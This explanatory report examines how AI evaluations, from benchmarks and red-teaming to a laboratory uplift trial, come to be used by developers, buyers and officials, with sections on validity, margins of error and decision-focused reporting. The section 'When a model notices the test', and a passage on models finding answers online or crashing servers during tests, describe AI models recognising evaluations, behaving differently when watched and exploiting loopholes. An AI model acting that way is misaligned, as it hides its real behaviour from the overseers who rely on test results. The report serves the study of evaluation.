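# How AI evaluations win acceptance from developers, executives and officials

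## What AI evaluations are, who decides with them, and what counts as adoption

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Developers, the companies that build and release AI models, evaluate new models before release. So do testing bodies in the US and UK governments and a few outside evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. The results bear on whether a company should release a model, whether a hospital or bank should buy it, and whether a government should restrict it. Most of the people who make those decisions have neither the training nor the access to check the tests. Researchers, developers and officials disagree about what would lead these decision-makers to rely on evaluations routinely.

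### The main kinds of test

In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk for policy researchers, Wei defines evaluations as tests of a model's "capabilities, tendencies, or behavioral profiles". This definition covers both capability and safety evaluations. Capability evaluations measure what a system can do, such as find flaws in software or help with laboratory work. Safety evaluations measure how a system tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold.

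Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports both capability and safety evaluations. The two names refer to a single model, which the company released in September 2026 with two levels of safeguards. In one capability evaluation, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on multiple-choice questions about virology, some with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. In one of the safety evaluations, testers sent the model harmful requests and examined its responses. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. A model could score very well on virology and still refuse every dangerous request, or score badly and refuse none, so a high capability score alone does not show whether a model is safe.

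The virology test is also a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. Benchmarks like this are cheap to run. Wei ranks evaluations from the least expensive and realistic to the most: multiple-choice benchmarks, questions with free-form answers, long tasks with many steps, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model.

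Red-teaming relies more on people's ingenuity than on a fixed list of questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic biological and chemical scenarios with the model and to rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, so someone has to decide what such a spread of ratings means.

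Developers tie such results to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back a model. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. No single score determines whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable capability on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a DNA design test, the model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic doubts that this test is a good indicator of whether the designs would work in a laboratory. The company concluded that it is hard to be fully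 confident whether the model passes CB-1, applied the safeguards as if it did, and judged that it falls short of CB-2.

All this comes from a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's runs to more than 200 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated two days later, covers attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, factual errors and deception of users, among other topics, and includes tests by outside evaluators. Even a long card can be hard to check. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that developers can give few details of how they reached their results.

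### One result on its way to a minister

Suppose a developer is a few weeks from releasing a model, and an outside evaluator finds that the model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a virology benchmark, compared with 22% for human experts.

The evaluator trusts that the version of the model it tested is the one the public will get. It has probably also worked in a hurry, on terms the developer set. It sends its score to the developer's safety staff, who are better placed than other readers to judge it and could repeat parts of the test. Even so, they rely on the evaluator's word that the questions are sound, that the scoring was fair, and that the answers were not in the model's training data.

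The safety staff set the score beside their own tests and the red-teamers' ratings, and conclude that the model has probably crossed the lower threshold and probably not the higher one. This is a judgement, and a reasonable one, but it is no longer a measurement. (The margin of error around the 60% has very likely dropped out by now as well.)

The staff recommend that the chief executive release the model with extra safeguards on biology. The chief executive can question them closely but cannot redo the virology, and so must trust that they weighed the evidence honestly with a release date approaching, and that the safeguards work. *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, in The Vanguard USA, summarises voluntary guidance that three US agencies issued in October 2026. The guidance advises organisations not to train, test or deploy a system, or resume doing so after a stop,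 until their top managers accept the level of risk, though those managers may misjudge it.

Next comes the government testing body. There are two that matter most here:

- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for risks to national security from within the Commerce Department, on an allocation that Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts at $10 million a year. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in 2026, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI.
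- The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading models before and after release and informs policymakers, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

Staff at these bodies can run their own tests, so they don't have to take as much on trust as the chief executive does. Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the models can do without those limits. But the testers have this access because the developers agreed to it, and they cannot make anyone act on what they find. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no federal official or AI company has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that the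 UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either.

The minister is last in the chain. Wei guesses that a policymaker may have about a minute for a one-page summary. The page will probably lead with a headline number, a single figure that summarises many test results for people who will not read the details, such as "Nearly three times the expert score in virology". To act on it, the minister has to trust the testing body, and through it the developer's staff and the evaluator, without being able to see where someone substituted judgement for measurement. The minister also has to trust the test's validity, the degree to which it measures what its users take it to measure. Even if everyone in the chain has been honest, a minister will naturally read the virology figure as a statement about weapons, when the benchmark measured answers to questions. How well those answers predict practical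 help in a laboratory is a separate matter.

### Who the decision-makers are

In this report, decision-makers are executives and officials who must act on evaluation results but usually cannot check them. They fall into three groups that face quite different choices.

The leaders of AI developers decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. They can release the same model on different terms to different users. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted people and organisations could apply for Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. These leaders have experts on their own staff, and they also have a commercial interest in the decision.

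Executives who buy AI decide which system to use, for which work, and with how much human checking. A hospital manager, for example, wants to know whether a system will summarise patient notes correctly on a busy ward. Risks such as biological weapons seldom affect these decisions. Buyers mostly see benchmark scores. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) list marketing material and procurement guidelines among the places where benchmarks now inform real decisions, but they think benchmarks are poorly suited to this use. An official choosing a system for a government agency is in much the same position as the hospital manager. CAISI has partnered with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, on how to evaluate AI systems.

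Officials and legislators, when they act as regulators, decide whether to restrict a model, what testing to require and how much public testing to pay for. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A bill before the House Science Committee (2026) that June would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days from enactment to establish an AI testing centre in law. Officials and legislators can bind the other two groups, and they are often the least involved in the testing.

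So one group can accept an evaluation that another does not. The 60% virology score could matter a great deal to a minister and not at all to a bank's head of operations.

### What counts as adoption

Since the 1970s, scholars have studied how governments use research, and the kinds of use they distinguish apply well to AI evaluations. The US National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), drawing on Carol Weiss, a leading scholar in the field, describes three. Use is instrumental when someone applies a finding directly to a decision, conceptual when findings gradually change how people understand a problem and what options they see, and tactical, or symbolic, when someone cites a finding to support a position they already hold.

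The virology score could be used in any of these ways. If the chief executive adds safeguards because of it, the use is instrumental. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers did something close to this in 2025, when they released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If the minister does nothing this month but starts to think of AI as a biosecurity problem, and a year later pays for more testing, the use is conceptual. If the chief executive had already fixed the release date and quotes the evaluation to show how careful the company has been, the use is symbolic.

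Adoption means that decision-makers routinely seek evaluation results and use them in decisions. Only instrumental and conceptual use qualify. A simple way to distinguish them from symbolic use is to imagine the opposite result. Had the model scored 5%, the first chief executive might have left out the extra safeguards, and the minister would have had less reason to worry. The chief executive with the fixed date would have released the model anyway and quoted something else. The National Research Council defends symbolic use on the grounds that once officials argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore the evidence or leave it unchallenged. That seems right, and symbolic use may be one way to reach adoption. But if it counted as adoption, a developer could fill a system card with test results, never change a release because of them, and still be considered an exemplary adopter.

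Conceptual use is harder to defend as a category because it is slow and leaves few traces. Officials often cannot say which kind of use they are making of a finding. Weiss also warned that the ideas that spread this way are often oversimplified or wrong, and called the result "endarkenment". The case for counting it anyway is that direct use is so rare that a definition without conceptual use would miss most of the influence evidence has on government. The Council cites an estimate that programmes backed by evidence of effectiveness received less than 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011. The William T. Grant Foundation's *One More Take on the Conceptual Use of Research Evidence* discusses a long-term study of federal policymakers that also found mainly conceptual use.

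The standard is still demanding. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before US government restrictions took it offline in 2026, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer reports that the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders, and that the evaluations seem to have had little effect on it. If that account is right, this was not adoption, even though the government had its own test results and took drastic action.

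People who want evaluations to meet this standard disagree about what stands in the way. Some researchers put rigour first, and think decision-makers have good reason not to rely on tests until they measure what they are meant to measure and predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Others would design each evaluation around a choice that a particular person has to make. A third group thinks acceptance depends mainly on who does the testing, and that results from a developer's own staff will never be persuasive enough. Supporters of legal and purchasing rules expect routine use only where a law or contract requires it. Critics of all four positions object that adoption does harm when results never stop or change a release, because the testing can make a dangerous release look responsible.

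## The view that evaluations must become more rigorous first

The best reason for putting rigour first is that decision-makers can't check results themselves. A minister who reads "Nearly three times the expert score in virology" cannot tell whether the test was sound. A clear summary or a respected letterhead might persuade the minister to rely on the figure, but either would work equally well for a bad test. Decision-makers' trust is therefore worth having only after the people who produce the results have removed the bad ones, because promoting evaluations before then also leads decision-makers to accept bad ones.

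*We need a Science of Evals*, an essay by the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, adds that evaluations may have to withstand a legal challenge. A decision not to release a model can cost its developer a lot of money, and the developer may fight it in court. Whoever made the decision would then have to defend the test against people who know the model better than anyone. Apollo did not think the evaluations of the time would hold up.

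### How a testing field matures

Apollo divides the growth of a testing field into three stages and illustrates each with aviation. In a nascent field, people try out different procedures and share few standards, as in the early twentieth century, when pioneers mainly wanted aeroplanes to fly reliably. In a maturing field, companies, officials and academics agree informally on good practice, though not firmly enough to support comprehensive law. Apollo's example is aviation between about 1920 and 1950, which includes the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944. A mature field has formal standards, statistical estimates of confidence and settled consequences for each result. Aviation reached this stage after about 1960. Apollo placed tests for dangerous capabilities in language models near the start of the sequence.

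By this account, testers in a mature field can say exactly what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, whether repeating it would give the same result, and how well results on current systems predict results on future ones. They can also give the kind of guarantee engineers use, such as a chance below 1 in 10,000 of a bad outcome under normal use. Anthropic is far from meeting this standard with Mythos 5.1, since it is uncertain whether the model falls above or below the CB-1 threshold.

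Weidinger and colleagues reach a similar view by looking at a wider set of industries. They argue that a science needs theories that yield testable hypotheses and instruments whose results are consistent and generalise beyond the laboratory, and that it must keep refining its measurements. AI researchers tend instead to build a benchmark quickly and expect it to be obsolete within months. Car safety developed differently. The industry first blamed drivers, which led to driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. When accidents kept rising, attention moved to the "crashworthiness" of the car itself, and Europe later extended that idea to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

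Weidinger and colleagues also want testing to continue once a product is in use, because trials miss some problems. Reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. AI evaluations seldom examine conditions so close to real use. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system.

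But rigour did not come first in aviation or car safety. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act more than thirty years before aviation reached the stage that Apollo calls "ready for law". The US agency that tests cars grew out of a 1966 Act, and much of its systematic measurement of braking and handling came afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues accept this, and list institutions among the things a science of evaluation needs. But agencies need money and powers, which come from governments that already take testing seriously. So some acceptance probably has to come before full rigour.

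### What goes wrong in a test

The most basic fault is weak validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Nearly half of the definitions that papers gave for what they were testing, such as "harmlessness", were contested. Small design choices can also limit what a score shows. If a benchmark reuses a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with by hand, and a high score won't show that a model can handle awkward ones. The review covers no papers after 2024 and excludes developers' private tests, and its reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded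 the same paper.

Leaked questions can also inflate scores. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, which may include published benchmarks and their answers, so a model can recall an answer it could not have worked out. David Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that even without a leak, developers often aim at well-known tests and in effect teach to them. Models can also find answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has logs of models looking up walkthroughs for hacking challenges online. In other cases, models crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it, or consulted newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair.

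The obvious remedy is to keep the test questions secret. In July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST began testing models on data that it keeps out of their training. In October the company Scale AI and CAISSI produced a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes a Scale executive on the importance of using questions that no model has seen. Manheim acknowledges that secrecy lets the public and policymakers see less of how a test works. Outsiders therefore have to take more of the score on trust, even though it is more accurate.

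Results also depend on prompting, the wording and format in which a tester gives a model a task. Apollo's essay, written in the GPT-4 era, cites Sclar and colleagues (2023), who found that subtle changes of format could shift the accuracy of some open models by as much as 76 percentage points. Prompting can also change how models rank. Google's Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with one prompting technique and lost to it with another. Days later, Microsoft published a third technique that put GPT-4 narrowly ahead of Gemini's record.

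Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, the newest from late 2025. Agents often coped well with technical failures, such as a service timing out, but failed when someone reworded the request without changing its meaning. They also frequently produced different outcomes when they repeated the same task. Accuracy had risen steadily since early 2024, but reliability had improved only marginally.

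Prompting matters most when the tester wants to find the limit of what a model can do. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester hasn't found the right prompt.

### Is 62% better than 58%?

Sampling error is easier to deal with because the mathematics is old and simple. Suppose two models each answer 200 questions, and a buyer sees model A ranked above model B because A got 124 right (62%) and B got 116 right (58%).

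The 200 questions can be treated as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. Another draw would have given slightly different scores, and the standard error measures how much a score typically varies between draws. For a score p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 3.4 points for A and 3.5 for B. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(3.4² + 3.5²), or 4.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of 9.6 points. The gap is therefore 4 points, give or take 9.6, so the data don't establish which model is better. They are consistent with anything from B being nearly 6 points better to A being nearly 14 points better. With these scores, reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 1,150 questions per model.

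A tester can compare two models more reliably if both answered the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the analogy of an exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. Giving both students the same exam rules out that explanation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question wherever possible.

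It works because only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better, and similar models tend to disagree less. The table keeps the scores at 62% and 58% and changes only how often the models disagree.

| How alike the models are | Only A is right | Only B is right | 95% margin on the 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers unrelated | 52 questions | 44 questions | 9.6 points |
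| Answers moderately alike (correlation of 0.5) | 28 questions | 20 questions | 6.8 points |
| Answers nearly identical | 10 questions | 2 questions | 3.3 points |

A's lead exceeds the margin only in the last row. The two headline scores are the same in every row, so a reader cannot tell from them alone which row applies. Someone has to publish, or at least analyse, each model's answer to each question.

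Testers can detect still smaller differences between models by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if the tester treats their results as independent. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

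Published margins of error are often missing or too narrow. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Margins can be too narrow when questions come in groups, such as ten questions about one passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. True margins would then be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported ones. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting statistical software for evaluations, warns that when a model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between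 two models.

All of this assumes that the buyer cares about questions like the 200 in the benchmark, rather than those 200 in particular. NIST's *New Report*, on a February 2026 publication about the statistics of evaluation, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Buyers nearly always want generalized accuracy, since a hospital's patients, for example, will raise questions that aren't in the benchmark.

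### When a model notices the test

Better statistics do not address the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. According to Bengio and colleagues, models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations during 2025, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that some models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

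A model's ability to detect tests damages an evaluation's credibility more than sampling error does. Sampling error is as likely to make a model look worse as better, and it shrinks as questions are added. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will produce reassuring results every time, and a larger test will only make those results look more reliable. Dangerous behaviour in a test is still a reason to act. But the absence of dangerous behaviour, the result a chief executive would most like to rely on, supports release only to the extent that the model would have behaved the same way unobserved, and a sceptical minister can reasonably ask how anyone knows that it would.

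### What standard-setters now ask for

Bengio and colleagues call the combined result of such faults the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Several official bodies are trying to narrow this gap.

The main US effort is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a test's objective, running the test and reporting the results. Smith (2026) sets out the main recommendations in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how the result will be used, and should say whether each benchmark measures it directly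 or is only a proxy. They should also report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. A tester who followed these practices could still publish the 62% and the 58%, but would have to print the margin of error beside them.

NIST does not seem to have finished AI 800-2. Its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page listed no final version in late November, and *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on AI 800-2, still cited the draft in July. *Best Practice* is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It asks evaluators to justify why a benchmark is relevant to real use, to inspect the questions by hand where they can, and to check automated grading against human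 judgement. It also warns that automation pushes testers towards whatever a machine can score, which may not be what they set out to measure.

Researchers at Princeton University welcomed the NIST draft but thought it focused too much on accuracy. They want evaluators to run each task several times, reword it, and record how serious the failures are. Executives can readily use this kind of information, which a single accuracy score leaves out. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough when a person checks its work but inadequate when it works alone. An agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one with the same score that fails unpredictably.

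*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site that does not necessarily reflect the organisation's official views, is broader and much less technical. It recommends balancing standard tests with ones that suit local languages and uses, and testing throughout a system's life. It also calls for training qualified examiners and finding ways to explain results to different audiences, fitting tests to each organisation's role, and involving industry, government, academia and civil society in developing them. It does not discuss margins of error. Most of the steps concern who does the testing, whom it serves and how the results reach people, so even people who want to close the evaluation gap may not expect better measurement alone to do it.

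NIST has also moved in that direction. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft, AI 200-2, that gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of one-size-fits-all tests.

### Deciding before the science is ready

Manheim accepts most of the technical criticism but still thinks waiting would be a mistake. He argues that trusting evaluations and ignoring them are both obvious errors. Policymakers are making decisions now, and if they set imperfect tests aside, they will rely on impressions or leave the industry to regulate itself. Even a bad evaluation provides some information, and the first piece of information is usually the most valuable. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may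 leave people unprotected.

The worked example partly supports Manheim. A hospital that must choose between the two models this week, at the same price, should choose A. If it had no earlier reason to prefer either and treats the two results as independent, the odds are still about four to one that A is better on questions of this kind. Those odds are good enough for a purchase that the hospital can reverse next year. They are not good enough for a careful researcher to announce a winner, and they would be a very poor basis for banning B.

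Imperfect tests are also useful when people know whether the tests overestimate or underestimate a model's ability. Bad prompting leads testers to underestimate a model. If a badly prompted model still gives real help with a weapon, and the test answers had not leaked into its training data, it is at least that capable. The developers who added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 did not need a precise measurement to justify them.

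Manheim's argument is weaker when flawed evaluations make a model look safer than it is. He writes that bad evaluations are informative, "especially when those receiving the information understand what is being evaluated", but most ministers and chief executives don't understand this. A minister who might have stayed cautious without any test results may lose that caution after seeing a clean result from a model that had recognised that it was being tested. The people who put rigour first therefore seem to have the better case for reassuring results, and Manheim for alarming ones.

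Both sides want better evaluation practice, and Manheim has led an effort to build consensus on it. Neither side shows that officials act more readily on stronger evidence. Manheim says that to use a result well, people need to know exactly what the evaluators did and which version of the model they tested, a detail many developers don't disclose. They need context, such as whether the capability is new and how fast it is growing. They also need agreement on what a company or government will do with the result, because information that changes nobody's actions has, in a formal sense, no value. He thinks company safety frameworks and regulation are slowly providing that agreement, but evaluations are changing faster than the frameworks for using them.

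## The view that evaluations should be designed around the decision they serve

On this view, a result has value only when it could change what someone does, so an evaluator should find out what that person is deciding before writing any test questions. Supporters accept that many tests are badly made. But they think officials and executives would ignore most results even if every test were sound, because the tests are designed around questions that nobody in charge has asked.

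Benchmarks mostly serve people who build models and want to know whether one version beats another. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) matches evaluation methods to the questions they can answer. A benchmark can show how often a system gives the most accurate answer, but researchers have to study people at work to learn whether AI assistants improve the quality of that work. A hospital manager needs to know whether an assistant improves the staff's work, but mostly gets benchmark scores.

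*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a "decision-maker's dilemma" in which leaders have to reinterpret abstract scores for settings that the tests never covered. A manager who reads that a system has an 11% "hallucination rate" (how often it makes things up) can't tell what the percentage is out of, or which users and conditions it applies to. More technical detail may only confuse the manager further, because they still don't know what the number means for a particular ward and its staff.

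Some fields have hardly any relevant tests. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 research records, mostly by title and abstract, and identified 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy. Governments may also run tests they don't publish. Pozniak and Sania want evaluators to divide officials' workflows into limited tasks that can be scored, leaving people to combine the outputs. For example, an evaluator could check whether a model summarises a draft treaty accurately, but could hardly score whether the model would have negotiated a better one. Governments pursue security, legitimacy and economic advantage at once, and deciding which of them counts as success is partly political.

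### What practitioners did with benchmarks

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them. Eight of them, including a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist, worked on products. Eight were researchers, and three worked on policy.

All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy seldom based major decisions on the scores. A very bad result could end a project, which one engineer called a "hammer blow", but a good result didn't guarantee a release. A software developer at another workplace, however, had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark. One of the policy researchers needed to know what a model could do in absolute terms, but benchmarks showed only whether it beat another model. An engineer compared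 a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to tell which of two people is healthier.

Academic researchers relied on benchmarks far more than people in product and policy did. One researcher said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks were generally easy to run, widely accepted and well supported, but people in product and policy doubted whether the scores would help them. Researchers didn't share this doubt because they wanted to know whether a new method beat an old one, which is what benchmarks measure. This contrast is the study's best evidence for designing tests around decisions.

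The stakes may explain part of the difference, since a weak paper hurts fewer people than a weak product. The study is also small and dates from 2024. It included no ministers or agency heads, so it is better evidence about the people who advise decision-makers than about most decision-makers.

### Wei's three recommendations

Wei, who works at the US think tank RAND, gave the talk on policy-oriented evaluations in May 2025 to people who wanted their tests to affect policy. Wei recommends starting with a capability that would "activate policymaker attention and action" if demonstrated. Officials have to care about the capability and be able to do something about it. An evaluator may therefore skip the most worrying capability and test one that fits officials' existing priorities and that they can address with a tool they already have, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention.

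The next recommendation is to weigh a test's realism against the resources it needs, since uplift studies are the most realistic tests but also take the most money, time and expertise. Regulators face the same trade-off when they decide how much testing to require. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes research, co-authored by the EU's AI Office, on how evaluations can provide useful information about risks without being too burdensome.

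Finally, Wei wants evaluators to report results with policy options and a concrete risk model, which explains how the capability could lead to harm. They should also relate results to risk thresholds. Otherwise, risk can increase greatly over a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, without officials noticing.

A minister's page written this way might open by saying that the model can probably help a science graduate with a step that used to need a specialist, and that the government could ask for stronger safeguards or pay for a laboratory trial. "Nearly three times the expert score in virology", now the headline, would move to a supporting line. But someone would have to establish that the model gives this help, and the benchmark can't do that.

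Wei's advice comes from practice, and the talk gives no evidence that officials respond better to such reports. Experiments on officials, including one that compared stories with expert information, are a better guide to how officials respond.

### Reports for different readers

Government testers accept some of this. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out what members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed on around a 2025 meeting in San Diego. AISI coordinates the network in 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. Evaluators should also describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings easy for non-specialists to understand and the conclusions clear to policymakers, while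 keeping the technical detail in the report.

The network left risk models as an open question, partly because some evaluations, such as a run of a public benchmark, don't measure a risk at all. The guidance it published in July, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the purpose of an evaluation as shaping every later choice. In its example, a company that screens job applicants with AI needs a different measure if it mainly fears missing strong candidates than if it mainly wants to filter out weak ones. But the guidance is similarly cautious about risk, and covers neither uplift studies nor how to interpret results. Governments have agreed that reports should be readable, but not on how to infer a danger from a score, which is what a minister most needs to know.

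AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises more specific advice from France's evaluation institute. The institute advises evaluators with limited resources to settle first who will use the work, which decision it should help with, and which results would lead that person to act differently. Evaluators who can't name such a result have a good reason to spend the money on something else.

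In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute recommends giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse a model. Trusted bodies, such as governments, can receive more sensitive material, and developers may need the full findings, including any vulnerabilities.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a website that does something similar with public benchmark results. All readers draw on the same records, but by default they see a summary of what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Specialists can switch to a research view. Where the research view lists the missing settings for a test, the summary reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Officials will see warnings like this often, because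 96.5% of the results lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and feedback on the cards was generally positive. One interviewee said "it's huge" how much time they save. The team has not yet systematically studied how well people use them. Like every other reporting reform, the cards can't make the underlying test more relevant to a decision. A minister might learn within a minute that a benchmark doesn't measure what the decision depends on, which is useful, but would still lack the evidence needed to make it.

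*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers how results inform decisions as well as how developers ran the tests. It draws on consultations with 23 experts and includes a three-page template.

### Evidence from people using AI

FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, is a plan to produce more relevant evidence. Schwartz and Waters describe a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of remote participants would do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report how they phrased requests, where they got confused and when they gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks without human users, and comparing the two would show how far performance in everyday use differs from performance under controlled conditions. A "metrics hub" would then turn the records into indicators for decision-makers, such as how often people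 had to redo the system's work.

One of their examples is a transport company that wants to know which steps in routing, handling exceptions and notifying customers AI can do alone, and which still need a dispatcher to check the output. A benchmark score would help the company very little. They also cite a field study of a workplace where benchmarks might have led managers to expect productivity gains. The study found instead that employees took on more tasks and that their work became more intense and fragmented.

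Schwartz and Waters report no results from the sandbox, so it remains unclear whether executives would use the indicators. A participant playing a dispatcher in the sandbox also has no waiting lorries or angry customers to deal with, and may check the AI's work more or less carefully than a real dispatcher would. The company would probably still need to run its own pilot before automating anything expensive.

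### A laboratory trial and an official's question

An official deciding whether AI models need stronger safeguards against biological misuse would want to know whether AI enables untrained people to do laboratory work that they couldn't do otherwise. In early 2025, most of the evidence consisted of scores. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, recalls that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it was unclear how much this would help a novice in a laboratory.

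*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but no instruction in the biology. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

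The main measure, which the team registered before the work began, was how many people completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

An official who had seen only test scores would probably have expected a large effect. Experts and skilled forecasters expected one too, predicting that 27% of participants would succeed with AI and 12% without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. No such advantage appeared at the laboratory bench, where people also need steady hands and have to recognise healthy cells by eye. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

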